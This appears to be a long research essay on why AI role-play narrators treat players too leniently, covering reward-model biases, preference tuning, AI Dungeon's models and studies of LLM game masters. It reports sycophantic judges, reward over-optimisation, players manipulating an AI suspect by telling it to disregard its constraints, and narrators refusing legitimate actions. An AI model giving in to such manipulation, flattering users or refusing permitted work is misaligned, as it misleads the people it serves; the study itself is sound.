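|---|---|---|
| Two highly violent acts | 6.53 | 2.27 |
| A mildly violent act, then an apology | 4.48 | 3.87 |

People who chose the violent version were the most satisfied, and people who read it without having chosen it were the least satisfied. A game developer who paid outside readers to compare the two versions would have concluded that the violent one was worse.

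Part of the gap comes from self-selection, since people who enjoy violent fiction were presumably more likely to choose it. Only 78 of the 480 participants chose two highly violent acts. The choice itself also seems to matter more than its result. In a follow-up with 241 people, Lagrange and colleagues asked participants to predict their satisfaction right after their first choice, before they saw what happened next. Those who chose high violence expected to be more satisfied (5.97 compared with 4.29).

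The experiments are also about harm the player's character inflicts, while leniency is about harm the character suffers. Someone who enjoys having a character attack a noisy neighbour may not enjoy seeing that character arrested for it. So the results show that readers are a poor substitute for players, but not that players want harsher consequences.

Even one person with fixed tastes can prefer mercy when judging each scene on its own, yet prefer a game in which mercy is rare. Suppose a thief has to get past ten guards. She sneaks past seven, and three catch her. Each time she is caught, punishment takes away 5 points of the player's enjoyment, and mercy takes away none. Sneaking past a guard adds 4 points if guards are dangerous, but only 1 if the player has learned that they always let her go. The player ends up with 13 points if the guards punish her and 7 if they let her go.

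| What the three guards who catch her do | Enjoyment from sneaking past seven guards | Cost of being caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three let her go | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| All three punish her | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| One lets her go, two punish her | 28 | 10 | 18 |

A rater who sees only one of the three captures compares losing 0 points with losing 5 and reasonably chooses mercy. Tuning on these ratings would therefore push the narrator towards the game worth 7 points, even if it started from the game worth 18, because each remaining punishment still looks like the worse response when seen alone. The points are lost in the seven scenes where no guard catches her, which the rater never sees.

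Which game is best depends on the point values. If constant mercy reduced the thrill of passing a guard only from 4 points to 3, the merciful game would be worth 21 points, more than either of the others. Some players probably do feel this way, though those who complain about AI narrators apparently don't. The example shows only that honest ratings of single turns can lead to a game that the raters themselves would enjoy less.

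Recruiting players as raters wouldn't solve this problem if they still judged one turn at a time, because in the moment the player, too, wants the guard to let her go. They would have to judge whole sessions, and perhaps answer a more specific question than which session they liked. People can make such judgments fairly consistently. When *Spoiler Alert* asked five expert readers how well each of six generated stories kept up its tension, four of them ranked the high-, medium- and low-tension groups in the same order as the paper's automatic measure.

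Judging whole sessions yields less feedback for the same amount of play, however. A session of 50 turns could yield 50 comparisons of single responses but only one rating of the whole game, and that rating wouldn't show which turns led to it. A player might give a session top marks because of a narrow escape on turn 40 that was exciting only because a guard had shown no mercy on turn 12.

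## How reward models score harsh and forgiving continuations

A reward model scores any text a researcher gives it, so its preferences about endings are easier to examine than a rater's. A researcher can write two endings for one scene, one that punishes the character and one that excuses her, and compare their scores. None of the most closely related studies has done this. They tested reward models on jargon, flattery, single words and everyday moral choices, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether reward models prefer forgiving endings.

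### Scoring a matched pair

The two endings should differ only in the consequence. In this invented pair, the attempt on the lock fails both times:

- Scene: The thief kneels at the guarded door and works her pick into the lock while the guard looks the other way.
- Harsh ending: The pick snaps. The guard turns, catches her wrist and holds up the broken end. "Wrong door," he says, and marches her down to the cells.
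- Forgiving ending: The pick snaps. The guard turns, catches her wrist and holds up the broken end. "Wrong door," he says, and waves her off into the street.

This pair tests whether the guard forgives too easily. A test of whether attempts succeed too often would need a pair in which the lock opens in one version and stays shut in the other.

Both endings have 26 words because length affects the score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) examined five reward models closely in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, and all five tended to score the longer of two short scenarios higher. Ten extra tokens multiplied a scenario's odds of scoring higher by roughly two to four.

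The method needs many scenes, which a language model can help write. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite each response to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both texts carried traces of rewriting. For the thief, a model would rewrite a harsh ending as a forgiving one, then rewrite that as a harsh one. A chat model might soften the final harsh version, so someone should check that the guard still takes her to the cells in it.

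The two endings should also be equally well written, which is hard to arrange. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make stories less predictable without changing anything else by raising the sampling temperature. When they rated four of these stories for coherence, the scores were 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary stories beside them all scored 5. A reward model that gave the less predictable stories lower scores might have been penalizing incoherence. Similarly, a reward model could score an ending where the character is released above one where they are arrested because it is better written, not because it is more lenient.

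The reward model scores each ending after the same scene, and the researcher subtracts the harsh ending's score from the forgiving ending's score. The researcher then does the same subtraction with the log probabilities that the narrator's base model assigns to the two endings. The endings share their first 20 words, which cancel out, so the base model's difference comes entirely from the last six.

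Suppose the reward gap is +0.6 and the base-model gap is −1.2. The arrest is about 3.3 times as probable as the release under the base model, but the reward model scores the release higher. If tuning starts from this base model, the log-odds of release after tuning are −1.2 + 0.6/β, by the tilting formula. The two endings are equally likely when β is 0.5, and the release is about 120 times as likely as the arrest when β is 0.1.

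One pair proves little, since the base model may just assign a low probability to the word "cells" here. The test needs several wordings of each ending and many scenes.

### Reading the two signs

Each pair gives one of four combinations of signs.

| Higher reward | More probable in the base model | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving | Harsh | Preference tuning pushes towards mercy against the base model, as the preference account predicts |
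| Forgiving | Forgiving | The base model already leans towards mercy and tuning strengthens the lean, which fits several accounts |
| Harsh | Forgiving | Tuning works against mercy, so any that survives comes from pretraining or SFT |
| Harsh | Harsh | Neither favours mercy, so a lenient narrator probably learned it from demonstrations |

None of these combinations establishes leniency, which also needs a reference rate. They indicate which way each stage pushes.

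When both signs favour forgiveness, the reward model may like mercy, or it may only like familiar text, as the human raters in the HelpSteer data did. Pairs from different genres can separate these two tastes. The researcher fits a line across all the scenes:

reward gap = a + b × base-model gap

Here b measures how strongly the reward model favors familiar endings, and a is the extra reward for the forgiving ending when both endings are equally probable. Suppose the base-model gap is +1 in a gentle tale and −1 in a grim survival game, and the reward gaps are +0.7 and +0.1. Then b is 0.3 and a is 0.4. A reward model that favored only familiarity would have an a of zero and would score the arrest higher in the grim game.

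DPO has no separate reward model, but the same subtraction works on the checkpoints before and after it. If the release was twice as likely as the arrest before DPO and six times as likely afterwards, DPO implicitly rewarded the release by β × log 3 more than the arrest, or about 0.11 with β at 0.1. Christian and colleagues compared chat models with a similar calculation and found that some of the largest differences came from words neither model would write, because the logarithms of tiny probabilities can differ widely. They corrected for this by weighting each difference by the word's average probability in the two models. Invented endings can distort the comparison in the same way, so researchers should choose ones that the narrator might plausibly write.

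### Why raw scores don't compare

Reward model scores are comparable only between continuations of the same scene. Bradley-Terry training uses the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every ending of the guard scene would leave those differences unchanged, so training does not fix the overall level. If a release scores 2 in one scene and an execution scores 4 in another, that is not evidence that the reward model favors executions.

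Reward models also score on different scales. Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the gender of a pronoun in sentences about various occupations and measured how much the score changed. The average shift was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. They attribute this difference to the models' different scales, not to bias, and they compare models by how often each version of a sentence scores higher.

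Counting how often one continuation outscores the other avoids the problem of units but discards the size of the gap, which determines how far tuning moves the narrator. One remedy is to measure the gap in standard deviations of the reward model's scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) rescaled its reward model so that scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the starting model. On that scale, a gap of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for any reward model.

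Very small gaps between scores may be numerical noise. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs with a different batch size, between 2% and 20% of the pronoun decisions changed, depending on the model. The thief's two endings differ by only a few words, so the same could happen with them.

An average over many scenes can also hide opposite preferences. In another of their tests, the reward model Skywork-8B scored stereotypes against their opposites. The opposite scored higher in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender pairs and 57% for race pairs.

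### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues made matched pairs for five features of chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three chat models acting as judges, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They report two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the response with more of the feature.
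- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

A test of harsh and forgiving endings would need to compare people's choices with the reward model's in individual scenes, as well as their overall skew. Suppose people and a reward model each favour the forgiving ending in 60 of 100 scenes. Their skews match, but if they choose those scenes independently, they would disagree in about 48. The reward model could, for example, favour forgiving endings in horror scenes and harsh ones in bedtime stories, where people might prefer the opposite. For sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models had a similar skew to people but still disagreed with them on many individual pairs.

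Across all five features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their preferences differed from people's more than half the time. They also strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and miscalibration there was only about 15%. Chat models used as judges favoured the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. This matters because chat models now judge many of the pairs in preference data, including Olmo 3's. A judge that favours agreement with the user might also favour scenes in which the user's plan works, although the sycophancy pairs contained opinions and no plots.

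Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 response pairs from the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response used it, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The researchers argue that reward models learn such slight imbalances and rely on them too much.

Skew and miscalibration can exaggerate this effect, however. Suppose raters have a 54.4% chance of choosing the jargon in every pair. A perfectly accurate reward model would then give the jargon a small bonus, about 0.18, each time. Its skew would be 100%, because skew counts only which response wins. It would also disagree with the majority of three raters in about 43% of pairs, because the majority often votes the other way by chance when the preference is this weak. An average miscalibration of 39.4% is therefore weaker evidence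 of a flawed reward model than it appears. The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to explain this way, because a reward model that disagrees with people more than half the time does worse than chance.

A reward model that scored the forgiving ending higher in nearly every scene might be exaggerating its raters' preference for forgiveness, or it might be accurately reproducing a slight preference. Distinguishing the two would require looking at how much higher it scored the forgiving endings.

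Developers can reduce such a bias once they have measured it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was labeled as worse. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. To do the same for a role-play narrator, a developer would first have to decide how often the forgiving continuation should be labeled as worse.

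### Pleasant events and good behaviour

Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran the closest test to a choice between outcomes. They took 4,807 pairs of short scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. In each pair, one scenario is more pleasant for the person involved. The prompt asked whether the following situation was pleasant, and the five reward models scored each scenario as a response. They scored the more pleasant scenario higher in 41.7% to 58.5% of pairs, which is close to guessing. The model with the best result on a standard reward-model benchmark had the lowest figure.

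When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, the share rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%. These reward models could evidently distinguish the nicer scenario, but they reliably scored it higher only when the prompt asked for a pleasant one.

This counts somewhat against the simplest preference account, in which a reward model gives pleasant events a bonus everywhere. The evidence is weak because a scenario is a strange answer to a yes-or-no question, and the models may have had no sensible basis for scoring it. The effect of the prompt is more informative. If a reward model treats "I pick the lock" as a request for success, it may reward a continuation in which the door opens, much as these models rewarded pleasantness when it was requested. That reward might mostly disappear if the user plainly requests a dangerous game.

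In a second test, the reward models scored 1,000 pairs of actions with their consequences. In each pair, one action follows a social norm and the other breaks it. The models scored the action that follows the norm higher in 88.0% to 95.1% of pairs. In one pair, Jerry can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one and gets a compliment on his teeth, or uses his partner's, and she ends the relationship and throws him out.

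Such pairs can't show whether a reward model favors stories in which bad choices end badly, because the action and the consequence change together. A low score could be due to the borrowed toothbrush, the break-up or both. A researcher could easily adapt the material by keeping Jerry's bad choice and changing only what follows. In one ending his partner throws him out, and in the other she laughs and hands him a spare. If the forgiving ending scored higher across many such stories, that would be direct evidence that the model rewards leniency.

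Four of the five reward models favoured a sentence that followed from the context over an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, even when the relevant sentence expressed a stereotype. Such models should therefore give lower scores to forgiving continuations that rely on an unexplained rescue.

The exception was InternLM2-7B, which picked the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. It also avoided stereotypes more than the other four, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that avoiding them made its choices less relevant. A reward model that similarly penalizes violence might score a senseless rescue above a continuation in which the character is wounded. However, when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence only about 13% of the time. A leniency test should therefore use the narrator's real prompt format, because another format may reveal a preference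 that is absent in actual role-play.

### Tastes inherited from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. Some of the original model's preferences remain after this training. Christian and colleagues measured this in 10 leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score lists of words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the other half asked for the worst thing.

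The Llama-based models ranked words of agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The difference is one of degree, since both families rated words of communion highly. On average, the ten top-scoring words included 5 words of communion and none of agency for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 of communion and 2.33 of agency for the Llama-based models.

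The models also differed in moral vocabulary. Among answers for the greatest thing, Gemma-based models ranked words of care higher, while Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher. These rankings don't show that a Gemma-based reward model would favour a scene where the guard lets the thief go, or that a Llama-based one would favour a scene where the thief is jailed. The Llama-based models ranked words of authority higher even as answers for the worst thing, so a simple preference for authority can't explain their rankings. Preferences among single words also may not carry over to scenes.

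The difference between the families goes back to pretraining. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any training as an assistant. They then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of both, with identical comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training on some 77,000 comparisons.

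In another set of runs, training on more data, roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, substantially reduced the difference. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from those from the other two families after that many comparisons. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group used a training method designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

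These results make the pretraining and preference accounts harder to separate. If leniency appeared only during preference tuning, a comparison of checkpoints would point to the preference account. But part of the reward for mercy could still come from the reward model's pretraining text rather than from raters' preferences.

Pretraining text can influence the outcome twice, first through the base model and again through a reward model built from it. If the thief goes free in 60% of a base model's scenes and the reward model inherits a small bonus of 0.1 for mercy, tuning with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1 raises the rate to 80%, even if the raters were indifferent.

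Researchers could measure how much of the reward gap is inherited from the base model by training reward models from two base families on the same comparisons and scoring the same matched pairs with both. Any difference between the two gaps would have to come from the base models. The part of the gap they share would be harder to attribute, because it could come from the raters or from a tendency common to most human writing.

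#### Does later training change a judge's taste?

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training changes which stories a model rates higher as a judge. They followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Every checkpoint wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured the probability that the model would name story A or story B as the better one instead of asking for a written verdict, a method that also works for base models.

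Tuning clearly made the models' stories more predictable, but it hardly changed how much the models favored predictable stories when judging. Measured by the other family's base model, stories from the tuned OLMo-2 checkpoints were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token, and those from the tuned Zephyr checkpoints were 24% to 25% less surprising. The best estimates put the growth in each tuned judge's preference for the more predictable story below one percentage point. The estimates are rough because there were only ten story prompts, and the data allow growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

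The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories when used as a judge. This is consistent with the idea that a model judge's preferences come largely from pretraining, though Zephyr's base model showed no such preference. The study measures predictability, which differs from leniency because a predictable story can end with an arrest. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so Nik Khah and Bahreini claim only that they didn't detect the expected shift, not that they know the direction of any judge's preference.

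Another of their checks, which may matter more for narrators, gave the judges a story written for the prompt and an equally intact one written for a different prompt. The judges picked the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. A judge whose scores barely depend on the prompt can't reward a harsh ending for suiting a survival game. Larger judges probably do better, but a small one could favour mild scenes in grim games even if it has no particular preference for mercy.

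The wording of the question also affected the judges' choices. Every judge reliably chose an intact story over the same words in random order when asked which was better, but every tuned judge failed this check when asked which was more creative. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time. A developer who wants a judge to value surprising setbacks should therefore be careful about asking it to judge creativity.

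### Rewarding happiness on purpose

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, with a reward for pleasant text and observed the effect on its stories. Labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and chose "the most positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and narrator, and the mood implied by events.

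About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train an effective reward model. Labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts. Yet two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A reward model can evidently learn a consistent preference from raters who often disagree, so noise in the ratings wouldn't stop a narrator from picking up a preference for mercy that raters share.

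In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original model continues with ordinary polite dialogue. In all three samples from the tuned model, the officer smiles at them, and in one he is "obviously pleased to see them". The continuations were only about a sentence long, so they show a friendlier manner but don't show that the characters face milder consequences.

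The penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the text readable. Ziegler and colleagues set it so that the KL divergence stayed near 10, which means that a typical happy continuation was about 22,000 times as probable as before tuning. In a version that used an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, the model produced strings of cheerful nonsense.

A programming error later provided an accidental control by reversing the sign of the reward while leaving the model writing natural English. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the opening. Training optimizes just as strongly for low-rated text when the sign is reversed, and the labellers' instructions determine which text is rated high or low.

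The labellers chose happy continuations because Ziegler and colleagues asked them to. Ordinary raters receive instructions about helpfulness and correctness, so the experiment shows how rewarding happiness would affect a model's continuations, but not whether the ratings used to train today's narrators reward it.

In a more extreme case, OpenAI researchers accidentally over-optimised a model until its stories all turned into wedding parties. The evidence for this is a brief second-hand account with no published data. The plots usually led to the wedding in a sensible way, so a reader of any single story might have noticed nothing odd. In at least one case, the model dropped the plot, inserted a section break and began a new story about a wedding.

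Its reward did not depend on the request in the prompt, whereas reward models for chatbots also score how well a response answers the request. Any bonus these models give for mercy should therefore be easier to override, and a player who clearly asks for danger may get a more dangerous continuation.

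## What happens in role-play games that people play

AI Dungeon has run on language models from before and after preference tuning became standard, so its history offers a rough check on whether leniency began with that training. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, launched the game in April 2019 with the smallest version of GPT-2. Players picked actions from a menu, and the replies were mostly incoherent. Later that year he switched to the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and let players type whatever they liked. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019* recounts that he also fine-tuned the model on interactive stories from ChooseYourStory.com, a gamebook site. *Here Be Dragons* gives the size of this material as 30 megabytes of text.

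AI Dungeon 2 let players do almost anything, though nobody had trained its narrator on raters' preferences. The writer Janelle Shane managed to eat the moon, according to mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game*. A commenter in the forum thread *AI Dungeon 2* complained that the game only agreed with and built on what the player said. In a sample session from 50 Years of Text Games, a wizard tries to fly and falls, then tries again within the same reply and succeeds. Later he rebuilds a ruined library by magic at the first attempt.

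The same narrator could also give players bad outcomes. At the start of his session, the wizard discovers that fire has destroyed the book he came for, and two filmmakers in *Here Be Dragons* played until the program declared the game over. These anecdotes can't establish a failure rate, but they count against the idea that narrators became permissive only after RLHF.

Gamebooks may explain some of the permissiveness. Their readers choose among actions that the author has already written, so the next passage usually begins with the chosen action under way. A model trained on such passages could learn to let any action the player types go ahead. It would then let a thief open a lock even if it had no preference for kind outcomes. The game also had a "Story" mode, in which players wrote part of the narration, so a narrator that accepted an outcome written in this mode was working as intended.

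Walton founded Latitude to run the game. In 2020 the company added GPT-3, which was also a plain text predictor at the time, under the name Dragon. A later review, *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling*, compared Dragon with two newer options, Mixtral and MythoMax. AI Dungeon's current model list, *AI Models and their Differences*, includes versions of DeepSeek, Gemma and GLM, as well as several models that Latitude fine-tuned.

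### What the developer says about its players

Latitude attributes players' complaints that modern models are "too nice" to RLHF, which it says has trained most models away from darkness, violence and conflict. The company is well placed to hear complaints because it offers many models to the same players. But it made this claim while AI Dungeon was releasing Wayfarer as the remedy, and it published no complaint counts or comparison of base and tuned models. Players who notice that their characters never die can't tell which stage of training is responsible.

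Advice to players gives the complaint some independent support, although it comes from the same company. Latitude explains to AI Dungeon players how to make Hermes 3, a pair of Llama models fine-tuned by Nous Research, less agreeable. Its suggested instructions for the larger model include "characters can be cruel and mean" and "bad things will happen to all characters". Latitude also warns that the smaller model sometimes refuses to write violent scenes. Its remark about violence and conflict could cover both refusals, which stop the story, and lenient narration, which continues the story with too mild a result.

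Other players have the opposite problem. The list includes advice on how to stop DeepSeek V3.1 from contradicting what the player's character says and Wayfarer from introducing conflict. Latitude also offers Hearthfire, a model for quiet scenes such as running a fictional coffee shop. Some players evidently want mild stories, and at least one tuned model annoys people by making such stories hard to get.

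### How Latitude made a harsh narrator

Latitude trained the first Wayfarer from Mistral Nemo, a base model with 12 billion parameters, using SFT in two stages. The first stage used 180,000 examples of instructions and responses in chat format, and the second used an equal mix of artificial text adventures and role-play.

AI Dungeon's developers made the adventures by having one language model narrate while another played. In each published scenario, the player model took on five types of user, with different starting points, such as the character's faction or location. Neither model could see the other's instructions, so the narrator could not always predict the player's actions. Each run ended at 8,000 tokens or when the main character died, so there was no later turn in which an ally could bring the character back.

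The developers describe the result as pessimistic, with frequent failure and no "plot armor", the protection that keeps a protagonist alive. They don't mention any preference tuning. If their account is right, training the model to imitate harsh examples was enough to make it a harsh narrator.

This doesn't test Latitude's claim about RLHF, because Mistral Nemo's base version had no RLHF to undo. The base model might have been fairly harsh already, or the 180,000 instruction examples might have softened it before training on the adventures made it harsh. Latitude has not published a comparison of the three checkpoints that would show which happened.

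The developers also don't name the model that narrated the simulations. If it was an ordinary chat model, as seems likely, then a tuned model could already narrate harshly when set up to do so, and Wayfarer would have made that behaviour the default.

#### Starting from a tuned model

Wayfarer Large is a better test of whether leniency is reversible. According to AI Dungeon, it starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through SFT and preference tuning. The company says players praise its rough, unforgiving combat. If the original Llama was lenient, further training removed much of that leniency. But this evidence is a developer's description of its own product, with no death rates for either model. Removing the leniency also wouldn't show where it came from, since training can change behavior learned at any earlier stage.

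Latitude built Harbinger, a related model, on an instruct version of Mistral Small and used DPO to reduce clichés and repetition. Latitude still advertises that players may face a sudden "GAME OVER", so DPO evidently doesn't have to make a narrator gentle.

Harshness can be as hard to switch off as leniency. To get a kinder story from Wayfarer, players can remove any mention of a "dungeon master" from their instructions and add words such as "nonviolent", but AI Dungeon warns that this doesn't always work. A narrator trained on failure may also make players fail more often than it should. If a thief has a 70% chance of opening a lock but Wayfarer lets her succeed in only 40 of 100 attempts, it is too harsh by 30 percentage points, even if players enjoy the result.

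### Three ways for a door to open

Players may describe several different faults as excessive niceness. In this version of the thief's scene, the only key is inside the locked room:

- *Leniency*: She tries to pick the lock, and the narrator lets her succeed more often than the odds allow.
- *Compliance*: She says that she took the key yesterday, and the narrator accepts this and lets her in.
- *Rule or state error*: The narrator loses track of the lock, and she walks through the door as if it were open.

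A locked door can open too easily for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Better odds won't help if the player can simply announce that she has the key, and a perfect memory won't help if the narrator is generous with every roll.

A claim that hurts the player can help distinguish compliance from leniency. If the thief says "The guard has already seen me", a compliant narrator accepts it and makes her situation worse. A lenient narrator may also accept it, but then make the guard friendly. There is no obvious reason for lost facts to favour either side, since a narrator can forget that the door was locked or that the thief has a key.

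Early versions of AI Dungeon could easily lose facts because the program kept no separate record of places or possessions. The model had to work out the state of the world from the recent text. Game Developer noted that the 2019 version sometimes lost track of the situation over several turns.

### A suspect who gives in

*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of compliance in a game that people played. In the study, 33 people interrogated Adrian Gale, a suspect in a missing-person case, in two 20-minute sessions. In one version, a single Llama 3.1 70B Instruct model played Gale from a long prompt. Ten players got a full confession, after an average of 33.6 turns. With so few players, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

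Some players succeeded by inventing evidence. One claimed the police could track a GPS device, and the suspect panicked and confessed. Another announced that the suspect's lawyer had arrived, then spoke as the lawyer and advised him to confess. Two players pointed out that he was an AI, for example by telling the model to disregard its constraints.

In the other version, the researchers divided the work among three copies of the same model. One chose which fact the suspect could reveal next, one wrote his reply, and one checked whether the reply conveyed the fact. Players had to find contradictions in his statements to advance the story. No player got a confession in this version.

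The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the program locked the confession behind four phases of the story. No player found more than three contradictions, and nine found none. The result shows that code can block a confession when a model can't, but not that the model became less compliant. Rahmati and Zhao classed about seven errors in the structured version as sycophancy, compared with two in the single-model version. These counts apparently exclude the confessions, which they recorded separately.

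It is also unclear whether ten confessions were too many. A human actor might crack under a good bluff, and the single-model version had no phases that players had to complete before the suspect could confess. Players didn't rate the two suspects significantly differently on how well they resisted revealing the truth.

Most of the single model's other errors did not help players. In 17.8% of its replies, the suspect seriously broke the story's logic, and 57.9% of these errors were invented alibis that the player could not disprove. The suspect could therefore be both too easy to bully and unfairly hard to catch. Rahmati and Zhao attribute his agreeableness to training on human feedback, but they tested no base model, and the GPT-2 anecdotes suggest that text prediction alone can produce something similar.

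#### Refusing the wrong things

A stricter referee can also make both kinds of mistake. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built an automated game master for a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons*. One model tells the story, and another judges whether each action fits the rules and the situation. A 20-sided die determines the outcome of fights.

The judge rejected at least one action from each of nine experienced players, and six of them found the rejections mostly legitimate. But it refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts have no bodies, and it stopped a female character from exploring alone while allowing a man to do so.

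Six players also said that the checks were fairly or very easy to get around. In a separate test of 11 kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery and lies about the rules, the attempts succeeded much more often with Llama 3.3 than with Gemma 2. A game master that is too strict with honest players can still be too easy for dishonest ones to manipulate. Making it reject more actions would address only part of the compliance problem and would probably frustrate honest players.

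Six of the nine players felt that their choices had little impact on the story. This resembles the complaint about lenient narrators, but the cause may be different. Berlaimont and colleagues gave the storytelling model only a plot summary and the last three phases of play, so an earlier bad choice would have no lasting consequences if the summary left it out. Five players also thought the model often misunderstood their intentions.

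### Narrators that overrule the player

In a larger test, *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* set up 100 games based on film plots and had six models narrate them, while another model played and tried to break the story. A checker ended each game at the first confirmed contradiction. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its games lasted beyond 20 turns.

Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of games ended with the narrator contradicting an established fact, and 11% to 31% ended with it failing to respect what the player had done. These categories can overlap. Blocking an action did not count as a failure if the narrator acknowledged the attempt and explained the result. In one failure, the player identifies a suspect and the narrator then claims that the suspect was never there, which is the opposite of leniency because it takes a success away from the player.

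The percentages for ignored or rewritten actions are easy to misread because longer games give a narrator more chances to fail. GPT-5.2 has the highest percentage, 31%, but its games averaged 33 turns, so it failed this way about once every 106 turns. Kimi-K2.5 has one of the lowest, 11%, but its games averaged fewer than three turns, so it failed about once every 26 turns.

The same correction for game length matters for ordinary players, who mostly don't try to break the story. When the simulated player cooperated, the share of GPT-4o-mini's games that ended with an ignored or rewritten action rose from 13% to 18%, but the games lasted twice as long, so the rate per turn fell by about a third. Contradictions of established facts became less than half as frequent per turn, but still ended 56 of the 100 games. A hostile player therefore makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

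Adding a system that summarizes earlier events reduced some errors but increased others. The share of games in which GPT-4o-mini broke a rule of the plot fell from 26% to 4%, but ignored or rewritten player actions rose from 13% to 38%. The paper suggests that the summaries lost the details of what players had done. If a summary reduces "the thief stabbed the guard" to "the thief got past the guard", the guard may greet the thief politely in the next scene. A player would probably call that too forgiving, even though the model only lost the record of the stabbing.

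The paper also proposes that models give way to players' claims to seem helpful. That may be true, but the test doesn't separate this explanation from others, and the results don't record whether each contradiction helped or hurt the player.

### Weak villains and weak consequences

A game in which failure matters usually needs convincing enemies. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 chat models played characters from novels, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. Judge models deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character.

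| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the decline in scores comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models already have trouble playing selfish characters, not just malicious ones. Villains lose roughly one more point per character than paragons, a moderate gap given that a single severe lapse loses five.

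The villains were typically too openly aggressive rather than too soft. In one scene, two scheming rulers should have tried to outmanoeuvre each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. One ruler also gave away the location of a key she should have guarded, which is closer to the kind of mistake that makes a game too easy.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, noting that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked much lower at playing villains than in general chat. But they tested no base models, and villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in their full collection of scenes. If villains are as rare in pretraining text, models may simply have had fewer examples to learn from. Villains in the test also combined cruelty with traits such as ambition, which probably makes them harder to play well.

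We would learn little about outcomes even from a perfect explanation of these scores, because the study measures how well models speak and act as a given character. A guard can threaten the thief unconvincingly and still lock her in a cell, or be very menacing and miss with every shot. The study's scenes also come from novels, and Yi and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to games. The findings are most relevant to whether characters forgive too easily, and much less relevant to whether locks open too often.

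### Checking success against the game state

*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring leniency itself. It used 125 games that use numbers to track things like a character's skills or how much another character trusts her. Each event has one condition for whether it can happen and another for whether it succeeds. The narrator announces which events happen and how they end, and a program checks these announcements against the numbers.

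This is an unusually clean reference because the numbers determine every result, without dice or a judge's opinion. If picking a lock takes a skill of 5 and the thief has 3, she must fail. The simulated player also chose at random from three actions that the narrator offered and didn't try to persuade it, so compliance with a player's claims can't explain the errors.

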